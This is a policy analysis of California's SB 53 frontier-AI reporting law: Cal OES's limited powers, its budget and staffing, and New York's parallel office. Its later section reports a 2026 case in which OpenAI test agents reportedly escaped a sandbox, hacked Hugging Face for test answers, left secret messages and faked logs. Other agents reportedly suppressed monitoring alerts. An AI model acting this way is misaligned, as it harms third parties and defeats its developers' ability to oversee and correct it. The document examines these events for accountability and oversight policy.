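The law does not require Cal OES to do anything with the summaries after storing them. Its duty to review covers only developers' incident reports, and its annual report to the Legislature covers only critical safety incidents. The clause that lets Cal OES share documents with other officials does not mention the summaries either. Cal OES may read them, and the Legislature presumably expected it to. The state could learn of a danger from the summaries before an incident happens, but the law gives Cal OES less to do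 with them than with reports of harm that has already occurred.

### Confidentiality and sharing

SB 53 exempts whistleblower reports, incident reports, and internal-use risk reports from the California Public Records Act. The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that these documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption applies equally to incident reports from developers and from the public.

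An exemption removes the public's right to obtain a document, but it does not stop a developer from publishing its own report. Nor does it stop officials from sharing reports within government. Cal OES and the attorney general may each send incident reports and whistleblower reports to:

- the Legislature
- the governor
- the federal government
- appropriate state agencies

Before sending a report, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. This requirement does not give the developer a veto.

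The list leaves out local governments, other AI developers and foreign governments. It does not clearly include New York's DFS office either, since "state agencies" in a California statute most naturally means California agencies. If a model attacked hospitals in both states, the two agencies might each hold a report on the same incident, but SB 53 would not clearly authorize Cal OES to send its report to New York. The developer could send both agencies the same information, and Cal OES could share its report with the federal government.

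Cal OES also does not have to share the reports it receives. It could review a serious one, decide that no further action was needed and tell nobody outside the agency until the next annual report.

### The annual report

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the last report. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

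In September the committee described these documents as public summaries. The statute requires Cal OES to send the report to the Legislature and the governor, but not to publish it. The attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblowers.

How much legislators learn will depend partly on how many incident reports Cal OES reviews. If it reviewed 200 in a year, it could show which kinds of failure were becoming more common without identifying any company. If it reviewed two, almost any useful detail might reveal the developer, because so few companies build frontier models. The working group hoped that reporting would guide future policy, but that requires a steady supply of reports, which the narrow final definitions make less likely.

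### Accepting a federal standard instead

SB 53 gives Cal OES one regulation-making power, which would let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

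A developer that wants to use this option declares its intention to Cal OES. It then complies with California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates California law. This could make otherwise voluntary federal guidance binding, but only for companies that chose to follow it. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

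The committee thought this power might be a first step toward a national reporting standard. A designation would spare companies duplicate paperwork, but Cal OES might get no incident reports from companies that switch to the federal document, because that document does not have to require reports to the state. Those companies would still have to send Cal OES their internal-use summaries, because a different section of the law requires them.

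### The Department of Technology's advice

Cal OES has no formal role in updating the law's definitions. The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, with the first due by 1 January 2027.

The department must consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies, which could include Cal OES. It should favor simple definitions that outsiders can verify and that let developers determine, before they begin training a model, whether the law will cover them. If federal law adopts a definition, the department must align its advice with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

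This review does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Those definitions determine what is reported to Cal OES, and the law assigns no agency to check whether they are too narrow. Cal OES could raise the problem in its annual report, but it would have trouble showing from its own records how many dangerous events developers did not have to report.

### Powers that SB 53 does not give Cal OES

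The California Legislature gave Cal OES several duties to receive, protect and review documents. It did not add the usual powers of a regulator.

| Power | Does SB 53 give it to Cal OES? | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| Demand more information | No | A developer may amend its report if it learns more |
| Inspect offices, records or models | No | None |
| Order a developer to change, restrict or shut down a model | No | A developer must warn an appropriate authority of imminent danger |
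| Fine a developer | No | The attorney general may sue for a civil penalty |
| Approve or reject a developer's safety framework | No | A large developer publishes its framework on its own website |
| Write general reporting rules | No | Cal OES may accept an equivalent federal standard |

In the earlier example, a model falsified a log to hide its actions from a monitoring program. Cal OES would have to review the developer's report and could ask to see the original log, but it could not use SB 53 to compel the developer to provide it. Cal OES could send the report to the governor or a federal agency and explain its concerns, which might put considerable pressure on the developer. It could not order the developer to stop using the model.

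SB 53 does not limit rights or remedies under existing law, so Cal OES and other agencies keep any powers they have under other statutes. The law overrides any city or county rule adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, which could matter for models built for military or intelligence work.

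### Penalties and the route to the attorney general

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the amount must depend on the violation's severity. Smaller frontier developers do not face these penalties, even for deliberately concealing an incident.

The July version had a more graduated scale of penalties. An unknowing violation that created no serious danger would have cost at most $10,000, and a first offender would have had 30 days to correct it. A knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe would have cost up to $1 million the first time and $10 million after that. The final law lowered the limit for the worst conduct and raised it for minor mistakes, though a court should set small penalties for those. The trade groups still objected to a possible $1 million fine for a "paperwork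 error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, but the final law has no such grace period.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the lowest level at which the penalties apply, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. A company could owe more for several violations, but SB 53 does not explain how to count them. A report that arrives 30 days late might be one violation or, on a more aggressive reading, 30. The penalty section provides only for monetary penalties and does not authorize the attorney general to seek a court order restricting a dangerous model, which SB 1047 would have allowed.

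The attorney general has to learn of a violation before suing, but SB 53 does not require Cal OES to forward the incident reports it receives. Cal OES may forward a report if it considers the attorney general's office an appropriate state agency, which it surely would if it suspected lawbreaking. The attorney general has no stated right to see every report.

The report may also leave out the information Cal OES needs to detect the violation. Suppose the developer discovered the falsified log on 1 March but did not report it until 10 April, more than three weeks after the deadline. The report must include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so the developer could truthfully write that the model falsified the log in February and omit when the company found out. Cal OES would have to ask about the delay, and the developer would not have to answer.

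Some violations are easier to detect. Anyone can see that a company has not published a safety framework, and Cal OES would know if an expected internal-use summary had not arrived. The sharing clause does not cover the summaries themselves, but SB 53 does not prevent Cal OES from telling the attorney general that one is missing.

An employee may be the best source of information about hidden violations. Someone who manages safety risks at a frontier developer can report a violation directly to the attorney general, including through an existing whistleblower hotline. That person might know when the company discovered the falsified log and whether it had followed its own framework. SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES the power to demand either fact.

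## Staff, money and technical skill at the Office of Emergency Services

For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, Governor Newsom proposed a budget of $3 billion and 1,914 positions for Cal OES. Only two of those positions were for work on SB 53, which includes reading reports from AI developers.

### What the agency normally does

The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), prepared for a hearing on 5 March, describes how Cal OES coordinates local, state and federal help during an emergency. Before a disaster, Cal OES helps local governments plan and train, and afterwards it obtains federal recovery money.

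The office passes most of its budget on to others. Grants and disaster funding accounted for $2.4 billion of the proposed total and about 641 positions. Emergency management had 533 positions and $271 million, and public safety communications, which includes the state's 9-1-1 system, had 257 positions and $306 million.

Cal OES also carries out the state's homeland security strategy, which includes overseeing the State Threat Assessment System and the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC). The governor's office describes Cal-CSIC as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence, for coordinating responses to cyber incidents, and for supporting operators of critical infrastructure such as water and power systems.

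Cal-CSIC also helps public bodies protect their networks. In May 2026 Cal OES was offering California's state, local and tribal bodies free membership in the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a national service that monitors cyber threats and warns its members about them. Federal funding for the service had ended in late 2025.

### The reporting portal

Developers and members of the public can submit reports in confidence through the SB 53 portal, which they can open from a link or QR code on Cal-CSIC's web page. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lists the two kinds of document the portal accepts: reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risk from the internal use of frontier models.

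The page gives developers little guidance. It does not define a critical safety incident or mention the 15-day and 24-hour deadlines, and it refers readers to the full text of the law. It quotes only the clause that requires large developers to send the summaries. Someone who wanted to report a chatbot's bad medical advice, for example, would have to read the statute to learn that the incident probably did not qualify.

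On the same page, Cal OES calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because developers' voluntary disclosures have been inconsistent. But the page has no template or good example of an internal-use summary. The linked form may include more detailed questions. If it does not, one company could send ten pages on its testing methods and another a single paragraph, and Cal OES would have trouble comparing them.

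The portal is on Cal-CSIC's page, which suggests that Cal-CSIC handles the reports. But the page doesn't assign the review to Cal-CSIC, and SB 53 assigns it to Cal OES as a whole.

### Estimates and requests

The Legislature passed SB 53 with only a rough idea of what it would cost Cal OES. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's floor vote after the September amendments, cited a new estimate from the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The committee estimated that Cal OES might need "the low millions of dollars annually" to receive the summaries, review incident reports, write the annual report and, if necessary, adopt regulations, depending on how many staff it needed. The agency might also face significant one-time costs for computer systems and extra work.

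Newsom's budget proposal asked for much less.

| | Cal OES | Department of Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, August 2025 | None, because the attorney general was to receive the reports | Eight staff and consultants: $1.1 million, then $2 million a year |
| Estimate, September 2025 | Possibly low millions a year, plus one-time costs | At least the low hundreds of thousands if it hired enforcement staff |
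| Governor's request for 2026–27 | Two positions and $618,000 a year | Eight positions and $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year |

The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee said the Cal OES money was to set up the two reporting channels, one for incidents and one for the summaries. Its description does not mention reviewing incident reports or writing the annual report, but the two employees would presumably do some of that work, since the funding was to continue every year.

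Committee staff noted that, of Cal OES's three budget requests to carry out new laws, only the SB 53 request did not roughly match earlier estimates. The administration said that late amendments had kept Cal OES's costs out of the bill's fiscal analysis. That is true of the August analysis, but the September floor analysis included an approximate figure for Cal OES, which it did not attribute to the agency.

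The request works out to $309,000 per position. Cal OES also asked for three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations, or about $223,000 per position. The higher figure for SB 53 may include software or outside contractors, but the agenda does not break it down or show a separate one-time sum for the computer systems expected in the September estimate.

It is harder to explain why the Department of Justice asked for eight positions, the same number as in August 2025, when it would no longer receive the incident reports. It still has to handle whistleblower reports and bring lawsuits to enforce the law, and a single lawsuit against a large AI company could occupy several lawyers for years. Even so, the state's plan gave the department four times as many positions as the Office of Emergency Services, which reads the incident reports.

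The Department of Justice might therefore gain some of the skills Cal OES lacks. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the eight proposed staff in the department's Consumer Protection Section. None of their job titles implies experience with frontier models, but the outside consultants the department planned to hire might have it. The consultants could help with an incident only if Cal OES forwarded the report.

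### The enacted budget

Cal OES cannot spend the money the governor requested until the Legislature appropriates it. In March, committee staff recommended postponing a decision on the SB 53 item. They also listed it among the items the subcommittee did not plan to discuss, so the hearing had no scheduled presentation on how Cal OES would use the money.

Newsom and legislative leaders announced a final budget agreement on 26 June, according to the California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026). They were trying to reduce the state's future deficits. The money requested for SB 53 would come from the General Fund, which also pays for schools, courts and health care. Early versions of SB 1047 would have charged developers fees instead.

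The California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026), an amending bill that both houses passed on 1 September, changed Cal OES's main General Fund item along with many others. Cal OES may therefore have received more or less than the two positions and $618,000 that Newsom requested.

A department's total funding shows little about what it spends on a program this small. The same bill gave the Department of Justice about $475 million from the General Fund and set conditions on particular sums, such as $6.7 million for fentanyl enforcement. None of those conditions mentions SB 53, but the department could still be spending part of the total on the law, because a budget item does not have to list every program it funds.

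Cal OES had the portal running by May 2026, before the fiscal year covered by the request began on 1 July, so it probably built the portal with existing staff and money. That is reasonable for an online form, but it does not show that the agency also had people who could assess the submissions.

### How much work two people could do

If five large developers each sent a summary every three months, Cal OES would receive 20 a year. Two people could read them carefully and still have time for a few incident reports, so the number of reports may not be the main difficulty.

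But the two employees would also have to maintain the portal, control access to confidential files, answer developers' questions and prepare the annual report. A serious incident could occupy both of them for weeks, just as public reports about the same event were arriving. Cal OES could move other staff to help, as emergency agencies often do, but a wildfire planner, for example, would need a lot of training before judging an AI developer's safety tests.

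With only two positions, each appointment matters a great deal, but the budget request specifies no job titles or qualifications for either. Cal OES could ask developers much better questions if one of the two had tested frontier models professionally, but it might depend on the developers' own explanations if both were hired mainly to run the portal.

### Which reports suit the agency's skills

Cal OES is best prepared for incidents that resemble its existing work. If a model attacked the computers of several water systems and people were hurt, Cal-CSIC could help trace the attack and warn other operators, while the rest of Cal OES arranged emergency supplies. Most of this work would not require the agency to understand how the model was trained.

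The theft of a model's weights is also partly a conventional cybersecurity problem. Analysts would look for the account the thief used, the files that left the network and any access the thief still had. They would need AI expertise to judge how dangerous the stolen model would be once someone removed its safeguards.

The match is weaker for the earlier example of a model that falsified a log. A cybersecurity analyst could do the useful first step of checking whether an intruder or an ordinary software fault had changed the log. If the model had changed it, the reviewer would need to find out:

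- whether the model did this once by chance or does it regularly in similar situations
- whether its training had rewarded it for appearing to finish tasks it had not finished
- whether the developer's correction stopped the deception or only made it harder to detect

People who train and test AI models are much better placed to answer these questions than people who defend networks.

Reviewing the internal-use summaries requires similar expertise. A developer might report that its tests found no ability to carry out a major cyberattack. That result means little if the testers gave the model only a few minutes and no hacking tools, since a real attacker might give it more time and the tools it needs. The reviewer would also need to know whether the developer tested the version its own staff use, which may have fewer restrictions than the public one.

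Cal OES's public documents show experience in emergency coordination, cyber threat analysis and homeland security. The budget request, the portal page and the governor's August announcement do not identify anyone at the agency who evaluates frontier models or studies deception in AI systems. Cal OES may employ such people without saying so publicly, or borrow them from another agency. Borrowing would be easier for incident reports, which Cal OES may share with other agencies, than for the summaries, which have stricter limits on access.

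### Lessons from the 9-1-1 project

Cal OES has bought technical expertise before. In May 2026 it asked for $141.9 million, about 230 times the annual request for SB 53, to continue replacing the state's aging 9-1-1 network. Cal OES's *Next Generation 9-1-1 Updated Roll Out* (2026) set aside $8.4 million of that for an outside company or another state agency to oversee and verify the work. A much smaller contract could give the SB 53 staff access to independent AI specialists.

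The project also raises a concern about how well Cal OES reports problems to the Legislature. The agency had expected to finish the new network by 2022 and now expects to finish in 2030. It paused the work after dispatch centers that had begun to switch over reported lost or misrouted calls. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office found that Cal OES had not given lawmakers critical details about its new plan. Staff of the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee said the agency's earlier updates "did not mention or understated significant challenges".

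Delays in replacing a telephone network are weak evidence of how Cal OES would handle an AI incident report, because a telephone network is very different from an AI model. The criticism of Cal OES's updates is more relevant, because legislators will rely on its annual reports to learn about AI incidents, and confidentiality will prevent them from checking much of the information themselves.

### The AI Cyber Defense Program

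On 10 August 2026 Newsom directed state agencies to create an AI Cyber Defense Program inside Cal-CSIC. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026), the program's tasks are to strengthen networks against attack, respond to incidents, and use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems. Newsom also ordered every state agency to designate an AI cybersecurity officer and told officials to give local governments and infrastructure operators more access to advanced defenses.

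The announcement lists SB 53 among the state's earlier achievements but does not assign the new program any work under the law or mention new money or positions. Caroline Thomas Jacobs, the director of Cal OES, said the program is meant to detect threats sooner and protect services such as water, power and emergency communications. Handling an AI company's report about a deceptive model is different from that work.

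The program could still help indirectly. Staff who use AI to search for software flaws would learn what current models can do, which would be useful when a developer reported a cyberattack. They would learn less about models that deceive their developers, unless Cal OES gave them time to study such deception.

Cyber defense work could also compete with SB 53 for the same staff. Newsom's office described a growing need for state cyber defenses as the federal government withdrew support, including a proposed cut of about $707 million to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main federal body for civilian cyber defense. Cal-CSIC also had to produce a state guide to collaboration on AI and cybersecurity under a separate 2025 law, for which the governor had requested two positions and $717,000 in the first year. Without extra staff, responding to an urgent attack on a hospital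 or water system would take priority over reviewing a developer's quarterly summary.

### The number of reports received

Cal OES's SB 53 page gives no count of the reports the agency has received. The agency may still have received some, since SB 53 does not require a running total and the agency's annual reports do not begin until 2027.

A single total would also be hard to interpret, because the portal receives both incident reports and summaries of developers' assessments of internal risks. Incident reports could be rare even if every developer obeyed the law, because the law defines incidents so narrowly. The summaries should arrive regularly, and a large developer that assessed its internal risks and kept to the default schedule would have sent at least two by August 2026.

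The annual reports may not fill this gap completely, because they do not have to count the summaries or any public reports that the agency decided not to review. Legislators would have to ask Cal OES how many documents the two employees were handling in total.

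## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack as a test of California's reporting system

SB 53 had been in force for six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task with little human direction. Cal OES took the view that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it in November.

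### The attack and its disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It intended to confine the agents to a sandbox, an isolated test environment without internet access. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. No human seems to have told them to do this.

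Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents were active in the company's systems for roughly two and a half days. They opened five customer datasets that appeared to be linked to hacking tests, and Hugging Face reported no effect on other customer-facing models or data.

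Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI also acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

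It is less clear when California's agencies first learned of the attack. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg in July that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Bonta said in early September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Neither statement includes a date, and Bonta's could mean only that his staff began following the public news.

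OpenAI knew of its role by 21 July at the latest, so if the attack was a critical safety incident, SB 53 required the company to report it to Cal OES by 5 August.

### Model weights and loss of control

One part of the definition covers unauthorized access to model weights, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents were apparently looking for test answers, and nobody has reported an injury. This part would not have applied even if they had copied a frontier model's weights.

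The part on loss of control requires death or bodily injury, so it does not cover the attack. The attack otherwise seems to fit. OpenAI's agents left the place where the company meant to keep them and did something it had not asked for, and OpenAI did not notice in time to stop them. If the agents had broken into a hospital's systems and a patient had died as a result, OpenAI would have had to report the same escape. The duty to report therefore depends much more on which target a model reaches than on how badly the developer's controls failed.

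OpenAI did not accept the label "loss of control" at a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on 10 August. John Lindsay, who works on security at the company, said the term had both technical and legal meanings. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he mentioned factors such as whether a model was pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it. On that view, an agent that hacks a third party to pass its test might still be pursuing its assigned objective. The dispute does not affect the reporting duty in this case, because this part requires a report only when there is an injury, and there was none.

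At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, overstated the requirement. She said a loss of control had to threaten 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that injured one person would qualify. Her broader complaint was still fair, since a cyberattack can do great damage without injuring anyone.

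Other companies' incidents fall outside the law for the same reason. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. In those cases an outside evaluator had mistakenly left internet access open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the committees that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If it also fell below SB 53's computing threshold, the law would not have required a report even if someone had been hurt.

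### A realized catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face attack matches the kind of event SB 53 calls a catastrophic risk. A model carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded its developer's control. The law lists each of these as a way a catastrophe could happen.

Arnold and Llerena describe the attack's financial harm as limited. Hugging Face had to investigate the breach and repair its systems, but nothing in its account suggests losses near the $1 billion threshold, even if a court counted the cost of repairs as property damage.

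Adding up several attacks would not meet the threshold either, because it applies to a single incident. The 17,600 actions against Hugging Face and other services could reasonably count as one incident, since the agents were pursuing one goal over a few days. Separate escapes in different tests, months apart, probably could not be counted together.

### Deception of the developer

The remaining part of the definition does not require harm, so it was the only realistic basis for a mandatory report. But it applies only if all of its conditions are met, and each is in doubt for this attack.

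In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they might simply have used every available means to finish the task. Public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they had done.

In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published more evidence from an investigation with Redwood Research, another AI research group. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The faked logs are close to the earlier example of the falsified log. About 1,200 agents found the message board where the messages were left, and 700 joined the attack.

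A faked log is good evidence of deception, but the state would still need to establish whom the agent meant to deceive. The law clearly covers a log entry invented to prevent OpenAI's monitors from noticing an escape. It is less clear whether the law covers an entry invented to get a better score from an automated grader, because a grader that scores test answers may not be part of the developer's "controls or monitoring". Investigators would have to examine the logs and any reasoning the agents recorded while changing them.

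OpenAI might also argue that the events took place during an evaluation. SB 53 excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so KQED read the law too broadly when it wrote that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That test was designed to elicit hacking within a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion. OpenAI could reply that concealment is an ordinary hacking skill, which a hacking test can be expected to elicit. That reply would be weaker if the agents had concealed their activity from OpenAI itself rather than from a simulated target.

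The state would have the most trouble showing that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do, and that this attack was far from causing mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. The state could answer that the agents had shown they could attack a real company from start to finish while evading oversight. Lindsay similarly told legislators that the attack was a real-world example of what AI can now do "completely autonomously". But a general increase in hacking ability would probably not be enough. The state would need evidence connecting the deception to disasters of the size in the statute, for example tests in which the same models concealed an attack on a simulated power grid.

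The argument that a report was mandatory was much stronger by September than in July, but it still depended on a contestable judgment about risk. If OpenAI discovered the faked logs only during its August investigation, it could also argue that the 15-day period for reporting the deception began in August, not July.

### What Cal OES and OpenAI concluded

Jonathan Snow, the deputy director who heads Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, attended the 10 August hearing. Mission Local quotes him as saying the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. An agency spokesperson later told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

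The spokesperson is right about the law's purpose. Snow's conclusion is also sound for the three parts of the definition that require harm. But he stated it before METR published its findings, and his quoted remark does not explain how he had assessed the possibility of deception. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the hearing, may not have prompted legislators to ask him about deception, because it described reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage and did not mention deception.

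Lindsay said at the hearing that he could not yet give a "categorical legal or policy classification" of the attack because OpenAI was still finishing its investigation. He offered to discuss the question with the committee afterwards. He made the offer five days after the latest possible deadline for reporting the attack itself.

The public does not know whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. Snow's remark concerned whether the law required one, and a company may report an event below the threshold. Anything OpenAI sent would be confidential. The public learned the details of the attack from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside investigators OpenAI had let in.

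OpenAI limited what those investigators could examine. Mission Local reports that they covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the seriousness of its security failures, or the quality of its response. An official would have learned little from their work about whether OpenAI had discovered something reportable before July.

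On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking through another company's security, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, noted that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. The request is consistent with the view that the existing law did not cover the attack, but it was a policy proposal, not a legal position on the July events.

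Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, because the vetoed bill had a broader list of incidents that did not require an injury. The state would still have had to show that the attack increased the risk of critical harm, so some of the argument over the deception clause would have arisen under that bill too.

### An earlier claim that OpenAI broke SB 53

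In February, five months before the attack, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without keeping the commitments in its published safety framework. SB 53 had made those commitments binding, so breaking them would violate the law even if nobody was harmed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk under the framework.

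This was a private group's accusation, not a state finding, but it shows how outsiders can use the law. Anyone can compare a company's published framework with its public conduct, whereas normally only the developer and the state can see an incident report. This comparison works less well for events inside a company's test environment, where outsiders cannot see whether staff follow the framework.

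### The attorney general's investigation

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The investigation also covered other cybersecurity incidents at the company. The subpoena allowed the state to demand information, a power that SB 53 does not give Cal OES.

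Bonta was also one of the officials who approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, as Shopifreaks reported, and he had signed a binding agreement with the company that included security commitments. One of these was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. His office may therefore have known more about OpenAI's safety organization than about another developer's.

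Alabama issued a subpoena over the attack before California did, even though California has a frontier AI reporting law and is home to OpenAI's headquarters. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced on 24 August that he had issued the subpoena. Earlier that month, he had joined other states in a letter asking OpenAI for information (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

### The complaint of 16 November

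California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on ending public nuisances. A public nuisance is a condition that endangers or interferes with the community at large. Neither law requires the state to show that an event met SB 53's reporting threshold.

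The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was therefore foreseeable. It also accuses the company of misleading the public by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored. No court has ruled on these allegations.

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when Bonta sued, according to IBTimes UK's account of the filing. If both figures are right and use the same definition, more than 50 losses of control had not been publicly reported.

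Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, which could leave the impression that the others were comparable. Some may have been brief escapes that harmed nobody, so the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 successful cyberattacks. The state needs the details of each incident to know how serious it was.

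It says that OpenAI has refused to provide them. According to the complaint, the company answered the attorney general's subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These gave only general descriptions of selected incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state considers this obstruction of its investigations.

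OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports his statement that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. In the quoted statement, he did not dispute the figure of 80 or explain why OpenAI had not described every incident.

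Two of the later events show how much SB 53's definition may leave out. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the state claims that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let training continue for another two hours. OpenAI would not have to report the escape as a loss of control unless it injured someone.

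The other event might qualify as a critical safety incident. According to the Associated Press, Bonta alleged that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exclusion for evaluations, which complicates the Hugging Face case, would not apply to agents in ordinary internal use. The state would still have to show that the agents actually did this, that they used deception to do it, and that it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

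The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, including monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might also count misleading statements separately, which would raise the total much higher. The order could still matter far more than the penalties, and SB 53's own penalty section does not provide for such an order.

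### Reporting, investigation and enforcement in different hands

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI decided to halt its tests and redesign the test environment. No state agency had a role in ending the attack. The state's work began afterwards and was divided between agencies.

| Task | Who carried it out | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the attack was reportable | OpenAI first, then Cal OES | SB 53's definition |
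| Reconstruct the events | Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators OpenAI admitted | Voluntary cooperation |
| Demand unpublished information | The attorney general | Investigative subpoenas |
| Seek changes at OpenAI | The attorney general | A lawsuit that a court has yet to decide |

One advantage of this division was that Cal OES's conclusion did not bind the attorney general, so the narrow definition of an incident did not prevent an investigation. If a single agency had held only the powers in SB 53, the state's inquiry might have ended on 10 August.

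When Bonta sued, four months after the attack, he was still trying to learn what the other incidents were. An immediate report to Cal OES might not have sped up his inquiry much, because the law requires so little detail. But a report in early August would have put an official account on file before OpenAI chose what to publish, and Bonta's staff could have compared that account with the company's later statements.

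Attorney General Bonta's office knows that OpenAI counts more than 80 losses of control, while Cal OES knows which incidents, if any, the company has reported under SB 53. Comparing this information could reveal a missing report, but only if OpenAI describes the incidents in enough detail to check them against the law's definition of a reportable incident. If any of the undisclosed events involved the kind of deception that the law covers, OpenAI could face a separate penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report it.

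## New York's oversight office in the Department of Financial Services

Before their law was final, New York's lawmakers also changed which agency would receive developers' reports. Under the bill they passed in June 2025, developers would have sent reports to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. Under the version Hochul signed in March 2026, they send them to a new office in DFS, the regulator of New York's banks and insurers. The office can register developers, charge them for its costs and write rules for them, but it did not hire its first full-time employee until September 2026.

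### The agencies in the June 2025 bill

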